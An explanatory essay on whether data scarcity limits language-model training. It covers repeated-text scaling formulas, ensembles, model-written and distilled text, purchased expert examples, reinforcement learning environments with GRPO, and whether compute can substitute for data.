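Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. The group fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

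effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first reading. Reading the text four times (R = 3) is equivalent to training on 3.7 times as much unique text, and reading it sixteen times is equivalent to 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however often the text is repeated. The smallest collection in these experiments, 100 million tokens, is about the amount of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian text left in a large web collection after filtering. By this formula, repeating it could be equivalent to at most 1.6 billion tokens of unique text, about a twenty-thousandth of DeepSeek's training set.

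The formula overestimates the benefit of training on the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing. After enough repetitions, the loss on new text began to rise because the models were memorizing. Two old techniques helped. Weight decay discourages memorizing by shrinking all the parameters slightly at every step of training, and the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately.

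An ensemble of five models did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gives a factor of 5.17. The group also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. This comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model used the original settings and smaller batches alone had raised scores by four points.

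A year later Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at the second reading. The number of readings at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones was

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

or about five at the usual 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. With half a billion unique tokens, they predict that the best model has 164 million parameters and reads the text 5.3 times. Beyond that point, more computing makes the model worse, however it is spent.

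Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and better recipes can move this limit. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that ensembles delay the point at which more passes over the same text do harm. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, saved 128 versions of a model during training and combined them. They matched an ordinary recipe that had about 12.9 times as much text, using 100 million tokens and many hundreds of passes.

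All these experiments used small training sets. DeepSeek's training set is more than 100,000 times as large as the one in Kim's main experiments, and nobody has published a test of ensembles near that size. Even if the fivefold gain held at that scale, it would be a one-time gain, and training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would use it up in just under two years.

### Text written by models

In back-translation, one network wrote training examples for another. Developers now generate trillions of tokens this way. *K2-Horizon* reports using models to write out the reasoning for 250 million mathematical problems and 259 million programming tasks, because people seldom publish such reasoning. A mathematician, for example, publishes the finished proof but not the failed attempts.

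The team did not check most of the answers. They argue that a model learns from every token, so a solution that contains "2 + 2 = 5" has one wrong token among thousands of useful ones. Discarding every solution with a wrong answer would also have made the collection less varied, and variety was their main difficulty. A model asked for a million programming exercises tends to repeat the same few. The team therefore combined independent features of each request at random, which gave 66 billion possible programming requests, and based other text on documents retrieved from the web. They tested the variety of the final collections by compressing them, since repetitive text compresses better. The collections compressed about as much as human text and code.

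Human text is still necessary. In the team's small experiments, mathematical and instructional text helped quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more valuable as models grew. The mixture that worked best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion parameters.

Training on model-written text can also cause what researchers call model collapse. If each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, rare words and unusual ideas disappear and the text becomes increasingly uniform. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, machine-written pages out of its web data for this reason. But the damage depends on how developers use the text. Kim and colleagues had a model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mix of that text and the original human text. The new model did better than the one that wrote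 the text. When an ensemble of eight models wrote the text instead, a single model trained on the mix kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

A model trained on the probabilities given by its predecessor, called the teacher, can outperform the teacher even though nobody has added any information. Mandal and colleagues, who train each model this way, offer an explanation. Suppose the training text says "the minister will answer the question". The text shows only that "question" came next. The teacher might give "question" 60%, "letter" 15% and "banana" almost nothing, so from the same sentence the new model also learns that ministers answer letters. The teacher learned this from the whole collection.

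Distillation, or learning from a stronger model, is easier still. The A.X K2 team used stronger open models to write part of its training text. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that distillation explains why open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Anyone who can query a closed model can collect its answers, even though its design and training methods stay hidden. This explanation is plausible, though published research also spreads methods. Distillation helps developers who are behind much more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from.

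### Paying for demonstrations

Companies also buy examples from experts such as doctors and programmers, but reliable figures for this spending are rare. SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, long one of the main suppliers, at more than $1.4 billion. This is one supplier's revenue from all its work, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spends on expert examples.

Buying text in bulk makes little sense. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Expert work is more expensive. If a specialist costs $100 an hour and types at the same speed without pausing, a billion dollars buys about 30 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's training set. Purchased examples are worth the price only if they are much closer to the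 task than anything on the web, as the Fisher transcripts were for telephone speech.

Some of the money now goes to reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a practice area for a model, such as a copy of a shopping website, with tasks to carry out and a program that scores the result. Barber and Denain surveyed this business for Epoch AI in January 2026 and interviewed 18 people in it. They cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Whether it did is not public. Computing still costs far more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

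### Tests and proof checkers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples. It attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares the attempts at one task with each other:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming problem and 20 pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of 7 and each failure an advantage of −0.14, so training strongly reinforces the steps that led to a pass. Nobody has to supply a correct solution, but the method uses computation on 980 failed attempts.

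In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from 1,000 attempts if they all fail, because they all get the same score. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000. For a model that succeeds once in a million, the chance is 0.1%. Computation can therefore replace examples only where the model already succeeds sometimes, and it usually gets that far by learning from text. This is why the K2-Horizon team put so much written reasoning into the early training, which they expected to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

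Their results in mathematics depend heavily on that text. On the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, the largest model scored 81% after the first stage of training on specially selected material and 92.5% after the fourth, before its own reinforcement learning began. The models that wrote the material may themselves have been trained by reinforcement learning. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, for areas such as web search and scientific reasoning, and merged them. This took 4.7 days. The team spent another 8.6 days on further training from demonstrations, partly to fix weaknesses in the merged model.

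Systems that play games or solve geometry problems come closer to learning without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated attempts at geometry problems. A program can check each attempt exactly, using the rules of chess or the logic of a proof, so in these fields the computer needs only rules that people have written down.

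For office work or software, people have to build the tasks and the scoring programs. SemiAnalysis describes much of this as routine engineering that AI companies hand to contractors, such as copying existing websites. One shortcut is to ask a model to rebuild an existing program, so that the original serves as found data that supplies the right answers.

The scoring program can also be wrong. In translation, the only automatic scores are ones that imitate human judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with such scores as its reward, and human judges ranked it lower than automatic scores did.

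### Whether compute can replace data

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is the true limit. The web grows roughly linearly while computing power grows exponentially, and text is already scarce in medicine, mathematics, good computer code and languages other than English. The joint scaling law for model size and data supports this, since a larger model leaves the data term unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues fixed the data at 300 trillion tokens in such a formula and found that the gains from larger models levelled off after the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in computing. Kim and colleagues estimate that computing for training grows fourfold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years.

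The argument that a data shortage won't stop progress rests on how much more researchers have learned to get out of the same text. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to find a way round the shortage, since companies will spend more on the problem as it gets worse. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a lack of data wouldn't stop AI systems from rapidly improving their own software. Its reasoning is that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so forecasts of such an explosion don't assume that training sets keep growing. It does expect a lack of data to slow the process.

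That argument is weaker if most past software progress came from better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer text saved more computing than newer model designs did. Forethought accepts that progress depends on improving data quality, which now relies on human experts and on software that people built. The argument then depends on whether models can take over that work. K2-Horizon is some evidence that they can, at least for mathematics and programming, where other models wrote most of the worked solutions.

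Much less of this applies to tasks whose results come slowly. A computer can test a thousand versions of a program in an hour, but a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment prevents relapse within five years needs patients and has to follow them for five years. Villalobos and colleagues think that models will eventually have to learn from real-world experiments if they are to know more about the world than people do. More processors would help to choose and analyse those experiments, but would do little to shorten the wait for results.
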